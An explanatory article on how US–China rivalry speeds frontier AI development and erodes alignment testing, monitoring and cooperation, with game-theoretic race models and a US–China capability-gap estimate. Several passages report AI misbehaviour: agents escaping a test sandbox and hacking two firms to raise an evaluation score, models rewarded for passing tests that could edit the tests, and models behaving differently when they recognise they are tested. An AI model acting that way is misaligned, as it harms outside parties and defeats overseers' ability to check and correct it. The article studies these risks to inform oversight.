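# Geopolitical pressure on AI development and its effect on alignment oversight

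## What alignment oversight needs and how rivalry between states reaches it

Geopolitical pressure on AI development is the effect that rivalry between states has on how fast companies build AI, how much they disclose and which rules bind them. The most important rivalry is between the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers and users intend. Alignment oversight is the testing, monitoring, research and outside review that people use to find out whether a system is aligned and to correct it if it is not. This work needs time, information about the system and, often, cooperation from people in other companies or countries. A government that fears a rival has reasons to limit all three.

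A handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI are among the leading Chinese developers. Much of the industry depends on chips designed by the American firm Nvidia, and Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The US Commerce Department controls chip exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under agreements with the developers. China's State Council and National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top planning body, set the direction of its AI policy. Independent testers such as the American nonprofit METR and the British government's AI Security Institute also examine models and investigate incidents.

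By December 2026 the best models work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company also warned that AI might soon be able to create the next generation of models with little real human oversight. If AI speeds up AI research, new models arrive sooner, and people have less time to examine each one before the next replaces it.

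### Why a well-behaved model still needs checking

Developers shape a model's goals through training rather than programming them directly. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, the model tries different actions, a scoring process rewards some of them, and training makes those actions more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. First, the reward is only a proxy for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to get it. Second, trainers see what a model does but not why, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training.

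If a programming model is rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests, one version of the model might aim to write working code and another to pass the tests. Nobody could tell them apart until the second version had a chance to edit the tests.

Something close to this happened in July 2026. OpenAI's agents broke out of the sealed environment where the company was testing them, got onto the internet and hacked at least two other firms, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Nobody had asked for the break-ins. Axios reported that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

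More testing helps, but frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. A clean result could therefore mean either that the model is aligned or that it recognised the test, and running more tests of the same kind will not settle which. How dangerous this is remains disputed. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, while the rest thought it less likely. That uncertainty is itself a reason to check whether models are aligned.

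### What oversight consists of

Testing should start before training, with a decision about which results would be alarming enough to change the plan. It should continue on intermediate versions of the model and then on the finished one. Good testers try to provoke bad behaviour instead of waiting for it, which takes weeks of skilled work. The finished model earns no revenue during that time.

Existing tests cannot establish what a model's goals are, so researchers also have to develop better methods, such as ways to read a model's internal workings or to supervise work too difficult for people to judge unaided. This research competes for staff and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI) with the effort to make models more capable. It also depends on openness, because a detection method that one laboratory keeps to itself protects only that laboratory's models, and a flawed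 method stays in use longer when fewer people can try to break it.

Once a model is in use, engineers monitor it by recording what it does, setting alarms, and reviewing what the alarms flag. Information from other companies is very useful at this stage, because a failure at one company can warn all the others if they hear about it.

Outside review exists because developers have an interest in their own models being rated well. Third-party evaluators need access to the model, some knowledge of how the developer trained it, and freedom to publish what they find. A security-minded government would want to restrict much of this to keep information from other countries.

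Finally, somebody must have the power to delay a release or stop a training run; otherwise, the oversight described above is only advisory. OpenAI paused its model training for a while in the summer of 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face incident had forced it to. One company can pause briefly on its own without losing much, but a long pause lets competitors gain ground unless they pause too. A long pause therefore depends on cooperation that is hard to get, first from other companies and eventually from other governments.

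### From a state's fear to a safety team's deadline

The pressure begins with a state's belief about its rival. The United States had aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in technology, but in September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a change of doctrine. For advanced chips, he said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". On 7 October, the United States introduced the first broad controls on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, building on earlier curbs against particular companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gave the reasons as China's advanced weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses.

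The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems as good as or better than people across all cognitive domains. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners voted for. The recommendation included giving the executive branch authority to sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also called for the Secretary of Defense to assign AI supplies a "DX rating", the top priority class for defence orders, which suppliers must fill first. Neither measure concerns testing or controlling what the program would build.

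In Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), the interviewer asked how the Commission had factored in the concern that people could lose control of AGI. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the push for AGI, replied, "I would rather have the United States government with this capability". He conceded that the country would have to confront risks along the way. His answer addresses who should own the system, but not the alignment concern that owning it might not mean controlling it.

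The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, President Trump's first day back in office. A week later its chatbot topped the American App Store, and Nvidia lost close to $600 billion of market value in a day. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry, as DW reported in *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025). His AI adviser at the time, David Sacks, argued that R1 vindicated Trump's decision to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. But Trump had revoked the order the day R1 came out, in keeping with an earlier pledge. Sacks was using a rival's success to justify a decision already made, a pattern to watch for when judging what geopolitical pressure has caused.

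A government that holds such beliefs can affect a safety team in several ways. Public funding and military procurement can impose deadlines on the team. Lawmakers can decline to require tests, or override the rules of other lawmakers who do, and the team then can't cite a legal requirement when it argues for testing to its own management. Secrecy restricts whom the team may talk to and what it may publish. Export controls, and the distrust that surrounds them, make it harder to find a partner in the other country. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to have most of these effects: less time for the alignment problem, money and staff diverted from safety research, more secrecy, and much less cooperation between the United States and China. Their argument is about incentives and needs cases to support it.

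A case from May 2026 shows nearly every step by which rivalry between states reaches oversight. The White House had drafted an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government and "trusted partners" access to a frontier model before release. The draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, recount that the White House cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already on planes. Sacks, who had by then left government, had telephoned the president that morning and reportedly relayed industry concerns that voluntary review could turn into a licensing regime, slow American developers and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". Binkley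 and O'Brien (2026) also quote this remark in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*.

The objection had some substance. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favoured the order, concede that a 90-day window before release is a real drawback, and that laboratories that take part release their models later than those that do not. They also doubt that CAISI has enough staff to get through the queue, since developers recently released six models in three months.

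The episode is good evidence, because the president himself named China as the reason, but it is not conclusive. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation", in which case China was a pretext. The order also dealt mainly with software vulnerabilities that AI could find and exploit, and only indirectly with alignment, though alignment testers would need the same early access. The White House released a version of the order on 2 June, after a delay of only twelve days.

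### The security dilemma

The fear at the start of this chain can feed on itself through a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and prompt a response. Missile defence in the 1960s is an example. A system that shoots down incoming warheads looks purely protective to its owner, but the other side sees its power to retaliate weakening and builds more missiles to restore it. Both spend a great deal and neither is safer. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit lunch in June 1967. Kosygin was bemused, according to the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021). McNamara made the case publicly that September in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967). In the passages that the blog Arms Control Wonk (2014) reprints, he called it the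 "action-reaction phenomenon" and held that it operated whatever either side intended.

AI may be worse than missiles in one respect, because it is harder to measure. States could count missile silos by satellite, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. Planners respond to this uncertainty by assuming the worst. Kuiken told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was. That rule is sensible for one cautious official, but if officials in both capitals follow it, each side will race partly against capabilities it has only imagined.

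The evidence that China is racing to build AGI is mixed. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks), according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The strategy focuses on spreading AI through industry, and the government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a state-led AGI project would need. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and the published strategy is weak evidence about any unpublished plans. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously racing, at least in public, but may feel compelled to start if the American talk of a race takes hold.

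That talk already has some effect on the people who would do the checking. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai that week, where a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for those in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single conversation, but it shows how a statement meant to rally Americans can weaken the Chinese officials and scientists American safety researchers would need to work with.

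### Commercial and geopolitical pressure

Companies would hurry even if China had no AI industry, because they compete with each other for customers, investors and staff. But a firm that comes second can still do well, and a government can impose the same safety rule on every firm in its territory. No authority above states can impose such a rule on them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that relative capability counts for more than absolute safety in a geopolitical contest, because defeat by a rival looks immediate and misalignment looks like a problem for later. Economists and game theorists have built formal models of this trade-off. States can also do things that companies can't, such as classifying research or forbidding exports.

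In practice, commercial and geopolitical pressure occur together. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. They said their employers could not slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", a phrase that covers domestic rivals as well as Chinese ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, raises the possibility that competitive pressures worsen geopolitical tensions, or the reverse.

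Developers also invoke China to serve their own interests. Transformer traces this to 2017, when Altman, seeking billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests before the release of powerful models, would let China take the lead. The companies' disagreements also tend to follow their business interests. Nvidia, which sells chips, maintains that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers who would buy those chips, wants tighter controls. Some of these people surely believe what they say, and a claim that serves a company's interests can still be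 correct.

This makes causes hard to identify. If an American laboratory cuts its testing from two months to two weeks, the reason might be rivalry with China or a competitor's upcoming product launch. The evidence for rivalry is better when a government takes something away from testers and cites China as the reason, though officials, like companies, can cite China when their real reasons are different.

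## Why rivals may cut safety: the mathematical models

A developer might cut safety work to stay ahead even if it understands the danger. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show why, and what would have to change for the developer to stop. It can't show that any real laboratory has cut safety work because of China, but it can expose the assumptions behind such a claim, some of which matter a great deal.

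### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that most later ones extend. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

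A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, the loss the team feels when a rival wins. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by dropping its own safety to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth s − D to the laggard, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore overtakes if s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e. To stay in front, the leader chooses s = D/e, or full safety if D/e is more than 1.

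With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If it chose 0.6 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth about 0.4 to the laggard and losing only 0.3, so it would overtake. The leader therefore has to come down to 0.4. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster reaches 80 percent. The laggard never overtakes in either case, but the possibility that it might is enough to make the leader give up most of its precautions.

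Geopolitics affects the model through enmity. Two companies in one country might each survive the other's success comfortably, but a government that expects to be dominated if its rival wins has an e close to 1. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) show in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that sharing the prize has the same effect as reducing enmity. If the winner has to give half its gains to causes that both teams value as highly as their own profits, effective enmity in the example halves from 0.5 to 0.25, and the leader's safety doubles to 0.8. The paper is about companies, and two great powers seem much less likely to sign such a pledge, let alone trust each other to keep it.

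### What rivals know about each other

More information can make this race more dangerous. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk if neither team knows either team's capability, including its own. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both teams know both capabilities.

In these models, whether a team cuts safety depends partly on what it knows about its rivals' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if that capability is low. Since the most capable team wins, the winner in this case cuts safety only when every team's capability is low. When all capabilities are public, the winner cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close behind, even if both are highly capable.

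This result depends on the values chosen for enmity and µ. When µ is 0.5, skimping on safety gives a team a large advantage, and if enmity is also 0.5, the same formulas give a 67 percent risk with public information and 78 percent with private information. The result also depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, which oddly implies that two exactly equal teams take no precautions.

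*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck affects who wins. "Decisiveness" is how much performance matters relative to luck. A state ahead by 0.2 in performance wins 55 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, and 98 percent of the time if it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases a state's chance of winning.

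States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, which the United States rushed partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

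It is unclear whether decisiveness is high or low in AI development. It is high when a new technology extends an existing one and low when developing it requires searching through many ideas. If AI progress comes mainly from applying more compute to known methods, decisiveness may be high, which is the less comforting case.

Sharing safety test results can also lead a competitor to speed up, because the results may reveal how far a laboratory has progressed. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and publishes a warning. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the warning raises the competitor's estimate of the laboratory's progress. For example, if one evaluation in five produces such a finding, and 80 percent of laboratories with a finding have passed a key milestone, compared with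 30 percent of the others, the competitor puts the chance that its rival has passed the milestone at 40 percent before the warning and 80 percent after it. The warning also makes rushing look riskier, but the competitor speeds up if the news about its rival's progress affects its decision more.

How far a rival trails the leader may affect whether it cuts safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not deploy the unsafe technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same model, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A very hostile state that is far behind may take the risk because it has little left to lose.

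*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for this. People played a simplified race, and their position in it affected how often they chose unsafe development. Their general appetite for risk did not explain their choices. Players in an experiment are very different from governments, but the result suggests that the pressure comes more from the situation than from reckless personalities.

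### A disaster that deters nobody

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race is under way, even the risk of a terrible disaster would not restrain the two sides.

In Tan's model, the players are two states, and either can deploy AGI first. The state that deploys first pays an investment cost and, if the system is aligned, takes the whole prize, while the other gets nothing. If the system is misaligned, both suffer the same catastrophic loss. The chance of alignment rises with the time spent on safety research.

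Suppose the prize is worth 60, the investment is 10, ruin means a loss of 100, and the chance of alignment is one half. A state that deploys first expects to gain 30 from the prize, lose 50 from possible ruin and spend 10 on the investment, for a total of −30. A state that waits while its rival deploys expects −50, so deploying is better than waiting even though the state expects a loss either way.

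Each state loses an expected 50 from the ruin whoever deploys, so the ruin doesn't affect whether a state prefers to deploy first. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". With these numbers, a state wants to deploy first once the prize is worth more than 20, though deployment has a positive expected value only above 120. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", where each state deploys despite expecting a net loss. A worse disaster widens this region. If the ruin doubles from 100 to 200, the region stretches from 20 to 220.

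The danger grows when each state trusts its own caution more than its rival's. Suppose each believes that its own system has a 50 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 40 percent. Deploying first now looks like a way to protect the world, and the minimum prize value at which a state would do so falls from 20 to zero. Michael Kuiken partly follows this logic when he responds to the worry about losing control of AGI by saying he would rather the American government had it. If officials in Beijing feel the same way about their own government, both sides may race because each thinks it is safer to deploy first.

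Tan's argument depends on the payoff from waiting. It assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of ruin, so holding back saves nobody. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a side that waits preserves the status quo, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the example above, both states would get 0 if neither deployed, which is better than −30, so a state that was sure of its rival's restraint would also hold back. Tan accepts something close to this, writing that a leader with reliable proof that its rival can't deploy for a long time would go back to weighing harms and benefits normally. The model therefore shows how states that expect the worst of each other can end up in the suicide region, but it is weaker evidence that states must end up there.

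The cancellation suggests two remedies. One is to penalize only the state that deploys, since a loss that only one state bears does not cancel. The experiment on falling behind also found that players chose unsafe development less often when the risk to themselves was high. Tan calculates that the deployer would have to put up collateral worth twice the ruin, and concedes that nobody could post that much, though a smaller sum would still help. The other remedy is to share the prize. With the numbers above, the state that comes second would need to receive about 45 percent of it for the leader to wait as long as the two states would jointly want.

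### How bad the disaster must be for states to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that Tan's comparison leaves out, in which both states hold back. Two states each choose once whether to race to superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and later wins has none. A safe win is worth 1. In the harshest version, losing to a rival is worth 0, and a catastrophe means a loss of C for both states.

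If two evenly matched states make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins 82 percent of the time, assuming little uncertainty about the technology. The paper's formulas then give a state these expected payoffs:

| What the two states do | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
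| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

When C is 1, meaning a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, but when both race, each gets a payoff of 0.28 instead of the 0.50 it would get if both paused. When C is 3, they face a coordination game, in which each does best to do whatever its rival does, so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. When C is 10, a state does better to pause even if its rival races. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game at a C of about 1.6, and pausing becomes the better reply to a racing rival at about 8.9.

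The result changes when one state has a lead, which matters for the United States. If a state has an advantage of 0.2 on the model's scale, it would pause once C passed about 1.4, even if its rival kept racing. The laggard would not pause until C reached about 3.6, because the leader's pause is its best chance to catch up. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard takes advantage by continuing to race, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". A leader's willingness to pause may therefore not be enough to stop the race.

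The 15 percent risk from racing is a judgment based on surveys of researchers. If the risk were 5 percent, two equal states would need a C of about 2.9, instead of 1.6, for a joint pause to be stable. The required C falls if winning brings a smaller advantage, or if there is more uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

Governments' behaviour depends on the value of C they believe in. Roussel and colleagues argue that this value has been rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. Their evidence on governments is thin, as it comes mostly from 2023 and 2024. It includes President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump had revoked more than a year before the paper appeared. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until it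 can be built safely. These points don't affect the algebra, but they are a reason to treat the paper's optimism about governments' current views with some caution.

### Holding back when each side can watch the other

Real rivals see some of what the other does and respond, rather than making a single irrevocable choice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety, meaning alignment research and society's preparedness, advances at its own steady rate. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays within what safety can handle. Once it goes beyond that, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

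The firms are pacing if they develop only as fast as safety does. Whether they will depends on the hazard they would face by racing. In an example where a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as a rival's progress lowers them, and safety advances at half of full speed, the dividing lines are at 0.5 and 1:

- Below 0.5, lasting restraint is impossible. Profits grow faster when both firms race, and the danger is too small to outweigh that.
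- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone.
- Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium and all-out racing no longer is. The danger is so great that a leader would slow down for a while even against a rival that never does.

In the middle range, both firms would prefer to pace but may still race. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9, in which a firm with a small lead considers slowing down against a rival determined to race. The firm would earn 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit if it slowed down, and 0.3448 if it raced at once. The difference is under 2 percent, but it is enough to keep the race going.

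In the model, faster progress on safety makes restraint easier. If safety advanced at nine tenths of full speed, the dividing lines would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because pacing would then give up very little growth. But if capability is already far beyond what safety can handle, the leader races forever, even under the strategy that would otherwise lead to pacing, because safety would take too long to catch up.

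In the middle range, the threat that cheating will set off a race deters firms from cheating, but only if the other firm would notice soon enough. If new capabilities stay hidden inside a company for six months and safety advances at half speed, a firm that cheats can build up a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone responds. Beyond a certain delay, pacing collapses. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who can see unreleased models, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

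This is compatible with the finding that teams are safer when they know less about each other, because information serves a different purpose in each model. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams learn their positions and then choose once, so they can use this knowledge only to work out how much safety they must give up. Here, a firm can use what it knows to punish a rival that cheats, which gives the rival a reason not to cheat.

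Trust matters as well as visibility. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and models a race in which a firm that stops can't restart, and each firm suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are reasonable. Quicker detection doesn't always help, because at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

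### How much speed the race adds

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster laboratories develop AI when they compete than they would under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each devote a fixed 5 percent of their compute to safety research and divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. Going slower lets safety knowledge build up before each new level of capability, but it also keeps dangerous models in use for more months.

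In one model, three racing laboratories put half their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for all three together, they would put 0.06 percent of their compute into it and finish in 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule that could delay the finish by no more than a year would leave the chance of catastrophe at 47 percent.

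Two forces explain the difference between these outcomes. The first is competition for commercial leadership. A laboratory that arrives a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all arrive together. But one of them wins the prize in any case, so the three gain nothing as a group from racing. The second force is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three, but each considers only its own third of the damage its speed might cause.

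Gan expresses both effects as a hurdle, the cut in cumulative hazard that would persuade a laboratory to accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule the hurdle is 0.25 percentage points, which reflects only a preference for getting the benefits sooner. If a laboratory counts only a third of the damage, the hurdle triples to 0.75 points. The contest adds another 7.5, for a total of about 8.3 points, or 33 times the hurdle under the common rule.

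The two forces strengthen each other. Without the contest, the laboratories would put 0.33 percent of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent. With the contest but without the externality, they would put in 3.1 percent and face a 33 percent chance. Only with both forces do they put in half of their compute. The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest therefore depends on the order in which the forces are removed. It is 91 percent if the contest is removed first and 39 percent if it is removed second, or 65 percent on average.

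In theory, open publication would remove both forces. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all three would work from one shared frontier. None could get ahead, and each laboratory's research would move everyone closer to danger, so each would take the whole hazard into account. They would slow to the pace of the common rule without being ordered to. Gan notes that this fails in practice because companies publish late, keep some work private, and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. The model leaves out foreign rivals, even though they are the whole reason a government worried about China would object to open publication.

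Partial measures would help much less than a coordinated slowdown. If one laboratory alone slowed to the coordinated pace, the other two would cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57 percent. Forcing all three to spend 25 percent of compute on safety would lower that chance only to about 54 percent, partly because the laboratories would respond by racing harder. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed.

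These results assume that racing at full speed is extremely dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent. The gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and the hurdle under racing falls from 33 times the hurdle under the common rule to about 7 times. The contest then explains 44 percent of the gap on average, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, the calibration fails, because no contest, however fierce, would make half of compute the rational choice. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though Gan points out that the risk given a full-speed takeoff should be higher than such general estimates.

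The 18 months in the headline comparison is an input, which Gan took, like the 75 percent, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories use half their compute for capability research, and then made the contest just strong enough to produce that choice. The model therefore estimates how strong the contest would have to be if laboratories were behaving rationally at that speed, and how much slower they would go if they decided together. It does not show that competition has made AI development this fast.

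### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

An agreement between rivals needs penalties for cheating if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a coordination game it mainly needs to assure each side that the other will hold back.

Some models produce a prisoner's dilemma because they leave out the possibility of a shared catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* defines a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The formula has no term for catastrophe, so pausing alone can only hurt a country, and the dilemma follows. Roussel and colleagues find that adding a shared disaster worse than losing the race can turn the dilemma into a coordination game. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar result in a model for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

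However severe the possible disaster, a state will hold back only if it believes that doing so makes the disaster less likely. It will not believe this if it expects its rival to go ahead regardless. This is why the states in Tan's model race no matter how bad the disaster would be, while those in Roussel and colleagues' model can stop.

Time to respond matters as well. Gan's laboratories each pick one speed for the whole period, so at the coordinated pace every one of them would gain by speeding up, and a voluntary pledge would fall apart. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can retaliate, which is how they sustain restraint without any outside enforcer. (Gan treats verified restraint between countries in a separate model.)

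Fudenberg and Koh's formulas suggest that states' concern for relative power is a weaker argument against an agreement than people often claim, provided each side can see what the other is doing. Suppose a rival's progress hurts a player exactly as much as its own progress helps, so that only the gap between them counts. The two players then gain nothing by racing side by side, and the lower dividing line, below which restraint is impossible, falls to zero. But racing also remains an equilibrium over a wide range, so restraint is not guaranteed.

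### What the models leave out

The models' outcomes vary widely with enmity, the harm from losing control and the value of winning, and nobody has measured any of them. The figures are therefore illustrations that can show the direction of a change's effect but are unreliable for predicting a date or a probability.

Several of the models also describe firms. Fudenberg and Koh remark in a footnote that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but they don't test this. Their firms care only about profits and, unlike states, have a government above them. States are also less single-minded than the players in a model. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration is trying to win the next election as well as compete with its foreign rival, so it may make choices that are bad for the country in the long run.

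Players in these models know how dangerous their choices are, and this is the simplification that matters most for alignment oversight. A team in *Racing to the Precipice* that picks a safety level of 0.4 knows it is accepting a 60 percent chance of disaster. A real laboratory doesn't know its level of risk, and it runs tests largely to find out. If it cuts testing to save time, it takes on more risk and also loses its best means of learning how much. Its managers, and the officials urging them on, could then believe their safety level was 0.9 when it was 0.4.

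## How close the United States and China are, and what safety work costs the leader

Most 2026 estimates put the best Chinese AI models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The American lead in compute is much larger, roughly tenfold. In the formal models, a leader's willingness to spend time on safety depends on the size of its lead, how much it fears the rival's victory, and how much the safety work slows it down. Researchers have measured the lead with some care, but they are much less certain about what China wants and how much safety work slows development.

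### How far behind Chinese models are

CAISI (2026) published the most detailed estimate of the gap. In April it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks. These standard sets of problems for comparing models covered cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing, which gives each model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty δ, chosen to best fit all the results. The chance that a model solves a problem is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability matches difficulty. DeepSeek V4's estimated ability was 800 points, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 1,260. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a problem by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given problem were about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. The American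 model closest to DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results imply a lag of only two months, mainly because DeepSeek chose different tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 90 percent for DeepSeek V4 and 96 percent for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, the scores were 44 and 78 percent. Public questions can leak into training data, and the best models now score so high on some public tests that those tests can't show much of a gap. CAISI picked its tests before seeing the results, so its estimate of the lag is more credible, although CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the comparison.

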